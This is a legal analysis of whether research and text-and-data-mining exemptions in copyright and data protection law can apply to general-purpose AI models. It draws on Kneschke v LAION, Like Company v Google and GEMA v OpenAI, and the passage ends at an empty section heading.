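# Can legal exemptions tied to a purpose survive general-purpose AI models?

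## One training run, many uses: what a purpose test is and where it can apply

Many laws forbid something in general but allow it for a particular purpose. Copyright law usually requires permission to copy a photograph, yet some statutes let a researcher copy thousands without asking, as long as the copying is for research. Data protection law restricts what an organisation may do with personal data but loosens some restrictions for scientific work. Newer AI laws contain similar exemptions for models that exist only for research. Each of these rules contains a purpose test, a legal condition that makes an exemption depend on what an act is for. If that purpose is scientific research, the rule is a research exemption. A stricter kind of purpose test, the sole-purpose test, fails if any other purpose is present. Legislators signal it with words such as "solely", "exclusively" or "for the sole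 purpose of".

A purpose test is easy to apply when an act has one likely use. A historian who copies old newspapers to count how often a word appears has no further need of the copies after publishing the count. The test is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which is trained on broad data, can do many different tasks and can be built into many products by other people. The developer trains the model once, but it may then help a chemist, draft letters for an insurer and write song lyrics for a teenager. The reason somebody copied the training data may be a poor guide to these later uses.

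Much AI development relies on exemptions of this kind. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists the rules that may permit training on copyrighted works: fair use in the United States, the text and data mining exception in the EU, and provisions in Japan, Israel and Singapore. Text and data mining (TDM) is automated analysis of digital text or data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A TDM exception lets people copy works for that analysis without the rightholder's permission.

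### From web page to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a general-purpose system into six stages, which overlap in practice and are sometimes carried out by different developers. Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet, and clean and standardise it. In pre-training, they feed the data to the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which produces a "base model". They then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material, such as a large set of radiological images. Next, they combine the model with other software to make a usable system, such as ChatGPT, which contains several models, including GPT-5, along with a chat interface and web access. They then deploy the system or release the model itself, and afterwards monitor and update it, mostly without repeating the pre-training.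 Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers have a strong reason to train one model for many purposes instead of a separate model for each.

Almost all the copying of other people's works happens in the early stages. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the steps. Developers download works, move them between storage media, convert them to other formats and make filtered subsets. They copy the dataset again to fast storage for training, and the computers temporarily hold batches of works during training. Deleting the files afterwards does not change whether the copying infringed. Saying that the copying happens once therefore means that it happens in one phase, which contains many copies. Even this is not always accurate, because major developers often keep their datasets for later projects.

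Copying can also happen after training. Some systems fetch and copy documents when a user asks a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Models can also memorise works. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may retain a work closely enough for the model to reproduce it, in which case anyone who copies the weights arguably copies the work too. The Office cites research in which a model called GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of a training set of more than 200 million documents. Where neither of these things happens, a person who uses the finished model copies nothing from the original works. Most of those who profit from a model never copy the works, so they don't need an exemption from the rule against copying.

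A finished base model "has many possible futures", Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann write in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright in the generative-AI supply chain. It may sit unused, go online for anyone to download, run inside a public service, or be trained further. The people at each step can differ in what they know, control and intend. For instance, the research group LMSYS Org took Meta's Llama model, trained it further on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, and released the result as Vicuna, which others could then adapt. Often, different organisations also build the dataset and train the model, as when the non-profit LAION curated the image collections used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

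Developers also differ in how much control they keep over the use of their models. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and can refuse particular uses. Others publish the weights, and the Copyright Office reports that people downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than six million times in a single month. A licence can prohibit certain uses of published weights, but Lee and colleagues consider such terms impossible to enforce. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), noted in its 2024 consultation *Generative AI second call for evidence* that a developer may already have an application in mind while training a model, or someone may choose the application only once the model exists. The second is more likely when one organisation develops the model and another chooses the application. Lawyers and engineers use the term "downstream use"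 for whatever people do with a dataset or model after it is made. Those people are often not its maker.

### A running example

Suppose a non-profit consortium of universities wants to study how models learn to connect images with text. It downloads several hundred million captioned images from the web, builds a dataset from them and trains a model that can describe images and generate them from text. It publishes its findings and puts the weights online for free.

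Three users download the model: a hospital uses it for research on medical scans, a company builds a chatbot on it and sells subscriptions, and an illustrator uses it to make pictures for children's books. Assuming the model has memorised nothing, none of the three has copied any image from the dataset. The photographers whose work is in the dataset never gave anyone permission. Some of the photographs show recognisable people, so data protection law applies to the consortium's work as well as copyright.

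### Three forms of purpose test

Some purpose tests depend on who acts. A statute may reserve its exemption for universities, libraries or other non-profit bodies, and the consortium then qualifies because of its status. Such a test is easy to apply, since a court needs little more than the organisation's founding documents. But status is only a rough proxy for purpose. The Copyright Office observes that a for-profit company could train a model to try out a new technique, publish the results and never sell anything, while a non-profit could sell subscriptions to its dataset. For American fair use it therefore asks whether the specific use serves commercial ends, whatever the organisation's status.

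Other tests depend on what the act is for, such as research, teaching or private study. The consortium aimed at research, which may be enough under an ordinary purpose test. The same facts may not satisfy a sole-purpose test, because the consortium also chose to give the weights to anyone who wanted them. If supplying the public, including companies, was a second aim of the project, then the project was not "solely" for research and the exemption does not apply.

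A third approach classifies the operation regardless of motive, typically by whether the copies serve computational analysis or human enjoyment, such as reading a novel or looking at a picture. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright liability for AI training, describes Japan's copyright exception for information analysis, which does not cover uses that unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner. If training counts as analysis, the consortium qualifies regardless of the chatbot subscriptions, and so would a company that did the same copying for profit.

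The illustrator is the difficult case because training may be analysis, but the resulting model makes pictures for people to look at. Meta told the Copyright Office that training identifies patterns across a broad body of content without extracting the protected expression in it. The Office rejected the general argument that training is therefore "non-expressive". It reasoned that developers train image models on attractive images because those lead to attractive outputs. The Office was assessing fair use, and legislators elsewhere are free to define an exemption by the technical operation alone. Still, its reasoning shows how hard it is to classify an operation without considering its output.

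Statutes can and do combine these forms, for example by letting only a university copy, only for research and only for TDM.

### Four questions

Any purpose test, whatever its form, has to come with answers to four questions if anyone is to apply it to the consortium and the three users:

1. What does a court or regulator look at: the person, the aim, the operation, or something else?
2. At what moment? Candidates include the download, the training run, the release of the weights and each later use.
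3. What happens when the purpose changes? The exemption might survive, lapse from that day on, or turn out never to have applied.
4. Who answers for the change: the consortium, the company that sells the chatbot, both, or nobody?

The answers depend heavily on how finely a law divides the process. In its consultation, the ICO treated collecting web data, developing a model and developing an application as separate purposes, even when one organisation does all three. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, go further under the EU's data protection regulation, which requires organisations to specify their purposes when they collect personal data and bars incompatible reuse. They treat training, validation and application as legally distinct stages, each of which may bring a change of purpose. If the stages are separated like this, the company selling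 the chatbot has begun its own activity, which it must justify itself, and the consortium's purpose is unchanged. Someone who sees a single project from download to subscription will say that a research project has turned commercial.

Fine slicing also makes it easier to say who is responsible, at least in data protection. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* (2024) distinguished the stages of a model's lifecycle from the supply chain, and noted that different entities may process personal data for different purposes. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ICO thinks organisations that modify open models on their own computers are likely to set their own purposes. They may therefore count as controllers (those who decide why and how to process personal data), separately from the original developer. Organisations that only deploy someone else's model often have much less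 say, because the developer has already decided much of how it works.

Copyright law is less consistent on this point. A company that copies no protected work needs no exemption at that stage, but this can change if the model it uses has memorised protected work. In the American case *Andersen v. Stability AI*, as the U.S. Copyright Office recounts, a court let a claim go forward against a company that had only downloaded and used a trained model, because the complaint sufficiently alleged that protected material remained inside the model.

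### Two starting positions

On one view, it is reasonable to judge an exemption only at the moment of copying, since courts judge most acts by the circumstances in which people perform them. If the consortium copied for research, a sale by a stranger two years later cannot change that. If later events could make the copying unlawful, the consortium could not know, on the day it starts downloading, whether it is breaking the law. The company is still responsible for what it does itself, including any output of its chatbot that reproduces a protected work.

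An argument that usually works against developers lends this view some support. *Position* treats unauthorised data acquisition and training as infringements in their own right, with no retroactive cure. If a developer's later actions cannot make unlawful copying lawful, it is hard to see why a stranger's later actions should make lawful copying unlawful. Legislators need not accept this symmetry, though. They can attach lasting conditions, as they do with tax reliefs that a charity must repay if it later turns the property to private use. An exemption can lapse coherently if the statute provides for this in advance and names who has to act.

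Critics argue that an exemption is meaningless if later uses do not count. The writer Andy Baio argued in October 2022, in a passage reproduced by Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, that handing data collection and training to non-commercial bodies "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability". He acknowledged that it was unclear whether training infringes copyright at all, but said a claim becomes harder to bring once the copying has taken place in a non-commercial setting. Critics use the term "data laundering" for collecting data under a research exemption and then using the result commercially. The Copyright Alliance, a rightholders' group, described to the Copyright Office an arrangement in which AI companies fund research institutions to build datasets, and sometimes models, which the companies then turn into proprietary products.

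This objection is strong from the photographer's side, because the harm is much the same whether the company copied the pictures itself or downloaded a model from somebody who had. If the first is unlawful and the second is lawful, a non-commercial condition mostly affects who copies the pictures. The Office, writing about fair use, observed that "compiling a dataset or training alone is rarely the ultimate purpose", and concluded that the copying has to be judged in the context of the overall use.

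The two camps are fairly close on the easy cases. If the company paid the consortium to assemble the images, few people would call the copying purely non-commercial, and the Office regards financial relationships between the parties as relevant evidence. If the company had no connection with the consortium and nobody expected a commercial product, the first view looks right. The disputed case is a common one between these two, in which the consortium takes no money but publishes the weights knowing that companies will sell things built on them. People disagree about whether a use that someone foresees is part of that person's purpose. In ordinary speech it need not be. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt, but does not drill in order to cause pain. But a consortium that could have restricted access and chose not to is in a weaker position than the dentist, who has no painless way of doing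 the job.

The ICO accepts that purposes are harder to define early in a model's life, but it still expects developers to consider then what the model will be able to do and what kinds of deployment it could lead to. Foreseeable uses are therefore part of the purpose from the start. In *Comments to the ICO on Generative AI*, Bhatti (2024), writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected that the uses of a general-purpose model are by definition unknown. She argued that the regulator should apply purpose limitation, the rule against incompatible reuse of personal data, to the organisations that fine-tune models for deployment. That would leave the first and largest act of collection without a purpose test. In its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), the ICO kept its original position and added that data protection law contains no "AI exemption".

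Some have wanted to drop such tests altogether. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, quote scholars who wrote in 2016 that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned" in the face of big data. Biega and Finck reply, drawing on computing research, that in many settings extra data brings diminishing returns, so a system can often do its job with much less. But the systems they examined rank search results, recommend products or make decisions about individuals, and an engineer can test how much data each of those jobs needs. A general-purpose model has no single job to measure the data against, so their defence applies to it only if somebody can first say what the model is for.

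## Kneschke v LAION: a research dataset that companies also use

The university consortium in the running example closely resembles LAION, a registered non-profit association in Hamburg that exists to promote research and education. In 2021 LAION downloaded billions of captioned images from the web to build a dataset that anyone can use for free, and companies commonly train commercial image generators on its data. The stock photographer Robert Kneschke, who took one of the images, sued LAION for copyright infringement. Two Hamburg courts have ruled against him, both accepting that LAION copied the image for scientific research, and his further appeal is pending.

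### The photograph and the dataset

PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reports that in April 2023 Kneschke discovered "heaps" of his photos in a LAION collection and asked the association to remove them. LAION replied that it held no copies, only a database of links to publicly available files. That is an accurate description of the finished dataset. LAION-5B, the dataset in the lawsuit, is essentially a table with 5.85 billion rows, each containing the web address of an image and a text that describes it. A developer who wants the images has to download them from those addresses.

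But LAION had to copy the images to make the table. Pesch (2025), a German law professor who published an English translation of the first judgment with her own comment, describes the process. LAION started from an American dataset that listed image addresses and captions from a more or less random cross-section of the web. It downloaded the images, used software to compare each one with its caption, discarded the pairs that matched badly, and recorded the addresses and captions of the rest. LAION said it had then deleted the images, but Kneschke disputed this.

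Kneschke's photograph came from the website of a stock agency that licensed his work. LAION got the watermarked preview that the agency showed to everyone, not the full image, which only paying customers receive. Since at least 13 January 2021, the agency had stated on its usage page that visitors could not "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site, and it gave downloading and scraping as examples.

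Kneschke asked the Hamburg Regional Court to bar LAION from copying the photograph for training datasets again, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. He objected only to the download, not to the link in the table or to any company's image generator. The judges therefore had to decide for what purpose LAION had made a copy that it said it needed only for a moment.

### Who may mine for research

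The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM). Anyone, including a company, can use Article 4 unless the rightholder has opted out. Article 3 covers only scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. Germany implemented Article 4 as section 44b of its Copyright Act and Article 3 as section 60d. A research organisation may rely on either.

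Section 60d combines all three forms of purpose test. The copier must be a university, a research institute or another institution that conducts scientific research. It must also pursue non-commercial purposes, put all its profits back into research, or work under a public-interest mandate that the state recognises. The copying must serve a particular operation, TDM, and a particular aim, scientific research, though neither the directive nor the German act requires research to be the only aim. Rightholders get no payment, which the Hamburg appeal judges described as a consequence of the legislature's decision, according to heise online's *AI Training*.

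A research organisation cannot use section 60d if it cooperates with a private company that has both a decisive influence on it and preferential access to its results. The drafters of the directive had in mind companies that control a research body as its shareholders or members. Without this rule, a manufacturer could found a non-profit institute, have it copy whatever the manufacturer needed, and receive the results before anyone else. An independent institute does not lose the exemption merely by letting an outside company see its results early.

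The directive does not define "scientific research", and the EU's later attempts to define it mostly concern data protection. The Hamburg judges took their definition from German legal commentaries.

### Why making a dataset counted as research

LAION argued, among other things, that it did not need a research exception because its copy was only temporary. German law exempts transient or incidental copies that form part of a technical process. On 27 September 2024 the Regional Court held that this exemption did not apply and that the copy needed another justification, because LAION had deliberately fetched the files to analyse them and had itself programmed their deletion.

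The judges found an exemption in section 60d. They understood scientific research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge, and emphasized "pursuit". Researchers often have to collect data before they can conclude anything from it, so a step can be research if it aims at later knowledge, even if the later work fails. Building LAION-5B may not have produced much knowledge in itself, but people could go on to learn from the dataset. The court accepted the undisputed fact that LAION had published the dataset for free as evidence of that aim, since this made it available to researchers who work on neural networks. Whether LAION also developed its own models was then irrelevant.

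Kneschke replied that companies used the dataset for their products. The court answered that use by other people did not change the character of LAION's work, and that research inside a company is still research, even though section 60d does not let the company claim the exception itself. Whether LAION's work was commercial depended on its nature, not on how the association was organised or financed. LAION gave the dataset away, and Kneschke had not argued that it served a commercial offer of LAION's own.

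The judges gave their fullest reasons for drawing the line there in their discussion of section 44b. They separated making a dataset from training a model on it, and both from using the model to generate images. Someone who makes a dataset may already hope it will lead to generated images, but cannot know how well the training will go or what the model will be able to produce. The court thought such a general intention too uncertain to decide whether the copying was lawful. It added that nobody can rule out that the results of TDM will end up in a model that competes with authors, so nobody could use the exception if that possibility were enough to defeat it.

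### The company ties

Kneschke also tried to show that companies backed LAION. One of the association's co-founders was head of machine learning operations at a company, and another member was a research scientist there. Kneschke alleged that this company had financed the dataset. He also produced a 2021 chat that he said showed a co-founder agreeing to give a company early access to a smaller version of the dataset in return for a USD 5,000 contribution.

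The court placed the burden of proof on Kneschke, because section 60d frames company control as a ground for excluding a body that would otherwise qualify. He had to show that the same company had both a decisive influence on LAION and early access to its dataset. The jobs of two members did not prove that their employer steered LAION's research, and Kneschke had not claimed that this employer got the dataset before others. The company in the chat might have obtained early access, but there was no evidence that it had a decisive influence on LAION. The judges could therefore leave open what the chat meant and whether a mere willingness to grant early access would be enough.

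### The appeal judgment and the failed opt-out

The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (case 5 U 104/24). According to its press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court found that making the dataset, taken as a whole, was applied research because it was a methodical and verifiable procedure directed at later knowledge. Commercial providers could use the dataset too, but this made no difference because no private company had a decisive influence on LAION. A summary by the Federal Court of Justice, which the picture-industry association published as CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), adds that LAION follows an open-source approach that gives everyone the results, including companies.

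The appeal judges also decided whether LAION could rely on section 44b as well, which the Regional Court had left open. The answer depended on whether the agency's ban on bots was machine-readable, because an opt-out for online material only works if it is. The Regional Court had leaned towards accepting the ban, which was written in ordinary English. It thought "machine-readable" should mean that a machine can understand the text, and AI programs can understand ordinary sentences. It saw a contradiction in letting developers use the exception to build ever better language models without expecting them to use such models to read an opt-out. It also suspected that LAION had suitable software in 2021, because its program could process captions. The outcome did not depend on these remarks, which Pesch considers questionable.

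The Higher Regional Court agreed that the agency's opt-out counted as Kneschke's own but found it ineffective. The judges reasoned that a program that can compare captions with images cannot necessarily evaluate extensive terms of use. According to *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the clause also failed because it did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer from the wording that the ban covered it. The court found that machines could not do this in 2021, and Kneschke, who had the burden of proof, had not shown otherwise. Because the judges considered what was possible at the time of the copying, the same clause might well bind somebody who scrapes the site today.

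This second ground makes the research purpose less important to the result. Section 44b has no research condition, so a company that had made the same download in 2021 for its own product would also have won on it. The research exception decides the result when a rightholder has opted out properly, because a research organisation may then still go ahead but a company may not.

### Before the Federal Court of Justice

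The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal because the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's top civil court, had never ruled on copyright and AI training. The Federal Court of Justice, which reviews only points of law, heard the case (I ZR 281/25) on 3 September 2026. According to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that only the dataset was at issue and that it did not matter whether anyone had later trained AI on it. Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, which left the question of whether LAION could justify it.

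Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not done any text and data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and the software had compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining, because it produces information about whether the image and text match. The wording of section 44b favours LAION here, because it covers the automated analysis of "one or more" works.

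The court did not rule that day. Koch explained that it must refer any open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Six days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the German judges were poised to do so. The only reported date for their decision is 17 December 2026, which comes from the headline of Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If they refer the case, Kneschke and LAION may wait much longer for a final judgment. The EU court already has a related case before it, in which Advocate General Szpunar gave his view of the Article 4 exception in November (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

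### How far the reasoning holds

The Regional Court's argument from uncertainty justifies ignoring a vague prospect of commercial use, since otherwise every act of mining would be unlawful, but it does not justify ignoring a definite plan. If LAION had agreed in advance to build the dataset to one company's specifications, the later use would have been foreseeable, and the court would have needed another reason to disregard it. The ICO does take foreseeable deployments into account.

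The court's reasoning leaves some room for a company to fund a research dataset and then use it commercially. The judges said that LAION's position might have been different if the dataset had served LAION's own commercial offer. Another company's commercial plans seem to matter only under the rule on decisive influence and preferential access. That rule is easy to satisfy by publishing openly, because nobody has preferential access to a dataset that everyone can download on the same day. A company that wants training data may not need it before its competitors do, so it could pay for all the computing, download the dataset on publication day like everyone else, and avoid the exclusion. The rule works against institutes that keep their results for a parent company, but photographers are worried about a different arrangement.

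The burden of proof weakens the rule further. Kneschke had to prove a company's influence over LAION as an outsider, using job titles and an old chat, while LAION knew who had paid for what. German law may be wrong to put the burden on him. The directive defines a research organisation partly by the absence of a controlling company with preferential access, which suggests that whoever claims to be one should have to prove it. The EU court could agree if the question reaches it.

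Kneschke also pointed out that LAION's statutes refer to promoting research, which is not the same as doing it. The Regional Court answered that preparing data for later research is itself research, and it inferred LAION's research aim largely from the dataset's free publication. Almost any free dataset might help some researcher one day, so this test alone would exclude very little. The Higher Regional Court set a somewhat stricter test, requiring a methodical procedure that others can check. LAION-5B meets that standard quite well, since outsiders can follow the links and compare the images with the captions. But a large company's data department may also work methodically. Such a company falls outside section 60d mainly because of its commercial status, rather than because of the definition of research.

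Free distribution is also an imperfect sign that work is non-commercial. It is strong evidence that LAION did not make money by selling the dataset, but weaker evidence about whether its funders benefited commercially, because a business can gain from a free good that makes its own product cheaper to build. The judges treated the source of funding as irrelevant. This approach had a basis in EU copyright law and protects universities that take industry grants, but under it courts will rarely examine the financial relationships that the U.S. Copyright Office considers relevant to fair use.

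### Data laundering

LAION is the main target of critics who speak of data laundering. Its image collections were used to train Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI built a business around. Andy Baio, who made the accusation prominent, also wrote about Make-A-Video, a video generator that Meta announced in 2022. Meta trained it partly on millions of short clips that university researchers had collected from Shutterstock, a stock agency, with the agency's watermark still on them. In both cases, a company benefited from data that outsiders had collected. If a company had sent its own bots to the same agencies, it would have had to respect any valid opt-out and could not have relied on section 60d.

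Defenders of the Hamburg judgments can reply that no permission passes from LAION to the companies. LAION-5B contains links, so anyone who trains on it must download the images again, and each download is a new copy that needs its own legal basis. Pesch commends the Regional Court for keeping these acts apart. She lists LAION's scraping, the later scraping by developers of image generators, the storage of images in a model through memorisation, the reproduction of training images in a model's output, and the copies users make when they input their own material. Under EU law, a company will normally have to rely on the opt-out-based exception for the developers' scraping. According to the headnotes to GEMA v OpenAI in Gesetze Bayern (2025), a Munich court went further and held that section 44b does not cover the training itself, at least where a model memorises the works. An order against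 LAION would also have been an odd remedy for the companies' conduct, because it would have stopped university researchers from using the dataset too.

This account of the law is convincing, and it answers the simplest form of the accusation, because LAION cannot launder copies that it never hands over. The companies still gain two advantages. They can use the results of the caption check, which required LAION to copy billions of images, without repeating the whole check. They are also somewhat harder to trace. Kneschke could find his photographs in LAION's public table, but he has no comparable list of the companies that followed the links, and he would have to identify and sue each of them.

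The reply also depends on the dataset containing only links. Section 60d permits copying for research and, at most, sharing within a limited circle of researchers, so it would not have let LAION put the images themselves on the open web. But if a research body collects the images, trains a model itself and publishes weights that have not memorised any works, a company that downloads the weights makes no new copy for the photographer to challenge. The laundering objection is therefore much stronger against research models than against research datasets like LAION-5B.

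### The consortium under the Hamburg rulings

The consortium would qualify as a research organisation more easily than LAION, because its members are universities. Its own study is also closer to what people ordinarily call research than LAION's making a table for others to use. Its copies for the dataset would fall under section 60d, so an opt-out on a photographer's website would not matter.

It is less clear that the law permits the training run, because neither Hamburg court had to rule on one. The Regional Court expressly left open whether section 44b covers AI training as a whole. According to the Federal Court's summary, the appeal judges called the later training irrelevant to their decision on section 44b. But Hogan Lovells reports that they also regarded training on the dataset as applied research and saw no reason to exclude AI training from the TDM provisions. Those remarks would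 help the consortium, but they went beyond the download that Kneschke had sued over.

If the exemption covers the training, publishing the weights for free should not endanger it, just as publishing LAION-5B for free did not endanger LAION's. The consortium would keep its exemption even though it could foresee users like the hospital, the chatbot company and the illustrator. It would also keep the exemption if the chatbot company paid USD 5,000 for early access to the weights, unless the company also had a decisive influence on the consortium. If the company held most of the votes in the consortium and received the weights a month early, the consortium could not rely on section 60d at all.

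The timing matters more if the consortium itself decides to sell the model. If the universities already planned to sell subscriptions when they downloaded the images, the work would serve their own commercial offer, and the Regional Court's reason for calling LAION non-commercial would not apply to them. If they thought of subscriptions two years later, the logic of the judgment suggests that the original copying stays lawful, because the judges looked at the situation when the dataset was made. Even then, Section 60d lets a research organisation keep its copies only as long as research or the checking of results requires, so the universities could not keep the images to train the next commercial version. The Regional Court did not discuss how long LAION could keep Kneschke's photograph, although the two sides disagreed about whether LAION had deleted it.

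## Like Company v Google and GEMA v OpenAI: a mining exception open to commercial use

A company that wanted to copy the consortium's images for its own product could not rely on the research exception, but it could rely on Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive, which lets anyone with lawful access to works mine them, for profit or not, unless the rightholder has opted out. In *Like Company v Google*, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, argued in November 2026 that training a commercial language model normally falls under Article 4. A year earlier, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court had ruled that the exception does not cover song lyrics that a model has memorised.

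### A purpose test without an end use

The directive defines mining as automated analysis that produces information. Article 4 permits copies made for that purpose and lets people keep them for as long as the mining requires. So the exception does contain a purpose test. It doesn't cover someone who copies a novel to read it, or a company that copies photographs to decorate its website.

But the test applies only to the analysis, whatever the results are for. A supermarket that mines customer reviews to set its prices qualifies, as does a linguist who mines them to study slang. The directive's preamble mentions business decisions and the development of new applications among the purposes of mining. A developer can therefore download works before it knows which products it will sell. A later sale does not count as a change of purpose, because the developer was always free to sell what it learned.

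The other two conditions, lawful access and the opt-out, provide much of the protection that a non-commercial condition gives rightholders elsewhere. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports Szpunar's view that developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or circumvent technical protection. For the opt-out to apply, the rightholder must have "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner", which for online material means a machine-readable one. Gauci, in *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*, sees this as part of a wider change in which machines interpret rules once written for human readers.

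The most common opt-out is an entry in robots.txt, a file that sets out which of a website's pages automated visitors may fetch. Cornelißen notes that Szpunar accepts this method and Google-Extended, a setting that lets publishers refuse Google's use of their pages for Gemini. Szpunar thinks even a clause in a site's terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. The Hamburg appeal judges rejected such a clause in LAION's case, but they were considering the software of 2021, so the two positions are compatible.

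These tools let rightholders allow or refuse mining according to its end use. A newspaper can stay in Google's search results and keep its articles out of Gemini, a distinction that Article 4 itself does not draw. But rightholders can only distinguish between uses that the crawler's operator has separated. A photographer who would allow their photos to be used for medical research but not for image generators has no standard way to tell a crawler so, and the operator may not yet know which it will use the photos for.

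An opt-out also has to be in place before the copying. Article 4 contains no procedure for removing works from a finished model, so a photographer who opts out after seeing a product prevents only later downloads. It is also unclear whether an opt-out on the photographer's own site binds someone who finds the same picture on a customer's site. Szpunar refers rightholders who want to check whether developers respect opt-outs to the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect opt-outs and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. A large publisher may learn from a summary whether a developer used its site, but the summary is unlikely to help someone looking for one photograph.

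Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, defends the opt-out as a compromise that spares developers from licensing every item and leaves rightholders some control. He concedes that easier access to data leaves less money for its owners, so no rule can fully satisfy both sides. He also argues that copyright still applies to what a trained system generates, so the training stage may not be the best place to protect creators. He accepts that the system only works if rightholders can use standard machine-readable reservations. Such reservations are being developed. Cornelißen mentions a common robots.txt signal against AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect.

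### Google and the Hungarian publisher

Like Company runs several Hungarian news sites that are free to read and funded by advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts the example on which the company based its lawsuit. In July 2023 one of its sites reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. Gemini described a 25-by-15-metre pool and critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt, but neither appeared in the article.

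Like Company relied on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in its articles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the Hungarian court saw the case as one about a chatbot that displays text partly identical to a publisher's website. Two of its four questions to the Court nevertheless concerned training. It asked whether training a language model on press publications involves reproducing them and, if so, whether Article 4 permits this. Article 4 applies to the press publishers' right as well as to copyright.

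Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training because they were hypothetical, and the Court only answers questions that the national judges need to decide their case. He said that nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so it falls outside the only right the publisher had invoked. He discussed training anyway in case it would help the judges, but warned that on these matters he would sometimes "express a provisional view only".

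### Why training normally counts as mining

Szpunar accepts that developers reproduce protected works when they train a language model. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), a legal analysis of the case, had argued that they may do so. Szpunar then interprets Article 4 by its text, context and aim, the Court's usual method, and concludes that the exception generally allows this copying.

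The wording supports this reading well. The definition covers "any" automated analytical technique, and the information it generates "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations". A language model's numerical weights record, among other things, which words tend to follow which others, and it is hard to see why these regularities would not be patterns.

The context also supports reading Article 4 as open to commercial use. Article 3 already covers research organisations, so limiting Article 4 to research or non-commercial use would make it largely redundant. In the 2024 AI Act, EU legislators required providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would be strange if the article had nothing to do with training them. According to the directive's preamble, the legislature wanted to encourage innovation in the private sector as well as in universities.

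Even a generous reading of a copyright exception must pass the three-step test, which comes from international copyright treaties and applies to the directive's mining exceptions. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) stresses that the order matters, because a court considers unreasonable harm only if the exception has passed the first two steps.

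The first step requires an exception to be clearly defined and limited in scope. Szpunar finds that training is a special case. The exception covers only one kind of operation, on works that the copier can lawfully access, and only until the rightholder objects. It can be narrow in the kind of copying it allows and still permit copying much of the public web.

The second step is more difficult. In 2000, a World Trade Organization panel ruling on an American exemption for music played in bars and shops asked whether the exempted use competes with the ways rightholders normally earn money from their works. Developers now buy licences for training data, and Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that Szpunar himself acknowledges this market. If selling such licences is normal exploitation, free training appears to conflict with it.

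Szpunar finds no conflict, partly on the premise that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such. A novelist who loses readers to machine-written novels that copy nothing from hers suffers a real loss, but not one that copyright exists to prevent. This premise does not deal with lost licences, for which the opt-out is a better answer. A publisher that reserves its rights can still sell a licence, so the exception removes the market only for those who do not reserve them. Counting lost licences also risks circularity, since some developers probably buy licences only because they are unsure what the law allows. Whether these answers are enough depends on how well opt-outs work, and opt-outs work badly for someone whose pictures are scattered across other people's sites.

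The third step allows some harm to rightholders, as long as it is not unreasonable. According to Schrepel, Szpunar accepts that free training reduces licensing revenue, but considers that individual licences would carry considerable transaction costs. Szpunar also suggests that a tariff may be preferable to separate deals where those costs are high. A developer that needs text from millions of sites cannot negotiate with each owner, and most owners would earn very little if it did.

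The size of the harm remains a question of fact, and the opinion gives little evidence on it. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, of which 18 cite no source, though he does not say they are wrong and calls several of them standard. Some survey evidence does point to harm. Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) describes a study that an international federation of copyright-licensing bodies conducted with the law professor Eleonora Rosati. More than nine in ten respondents agreed that generative AI had already hurt their earnings. However, the federation surveyed its own members, who have an interest in the answer, and their losses may come from competing output, which Szpunar does not count, as well as from unpaid training.

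### Why live retrieval is a separate question

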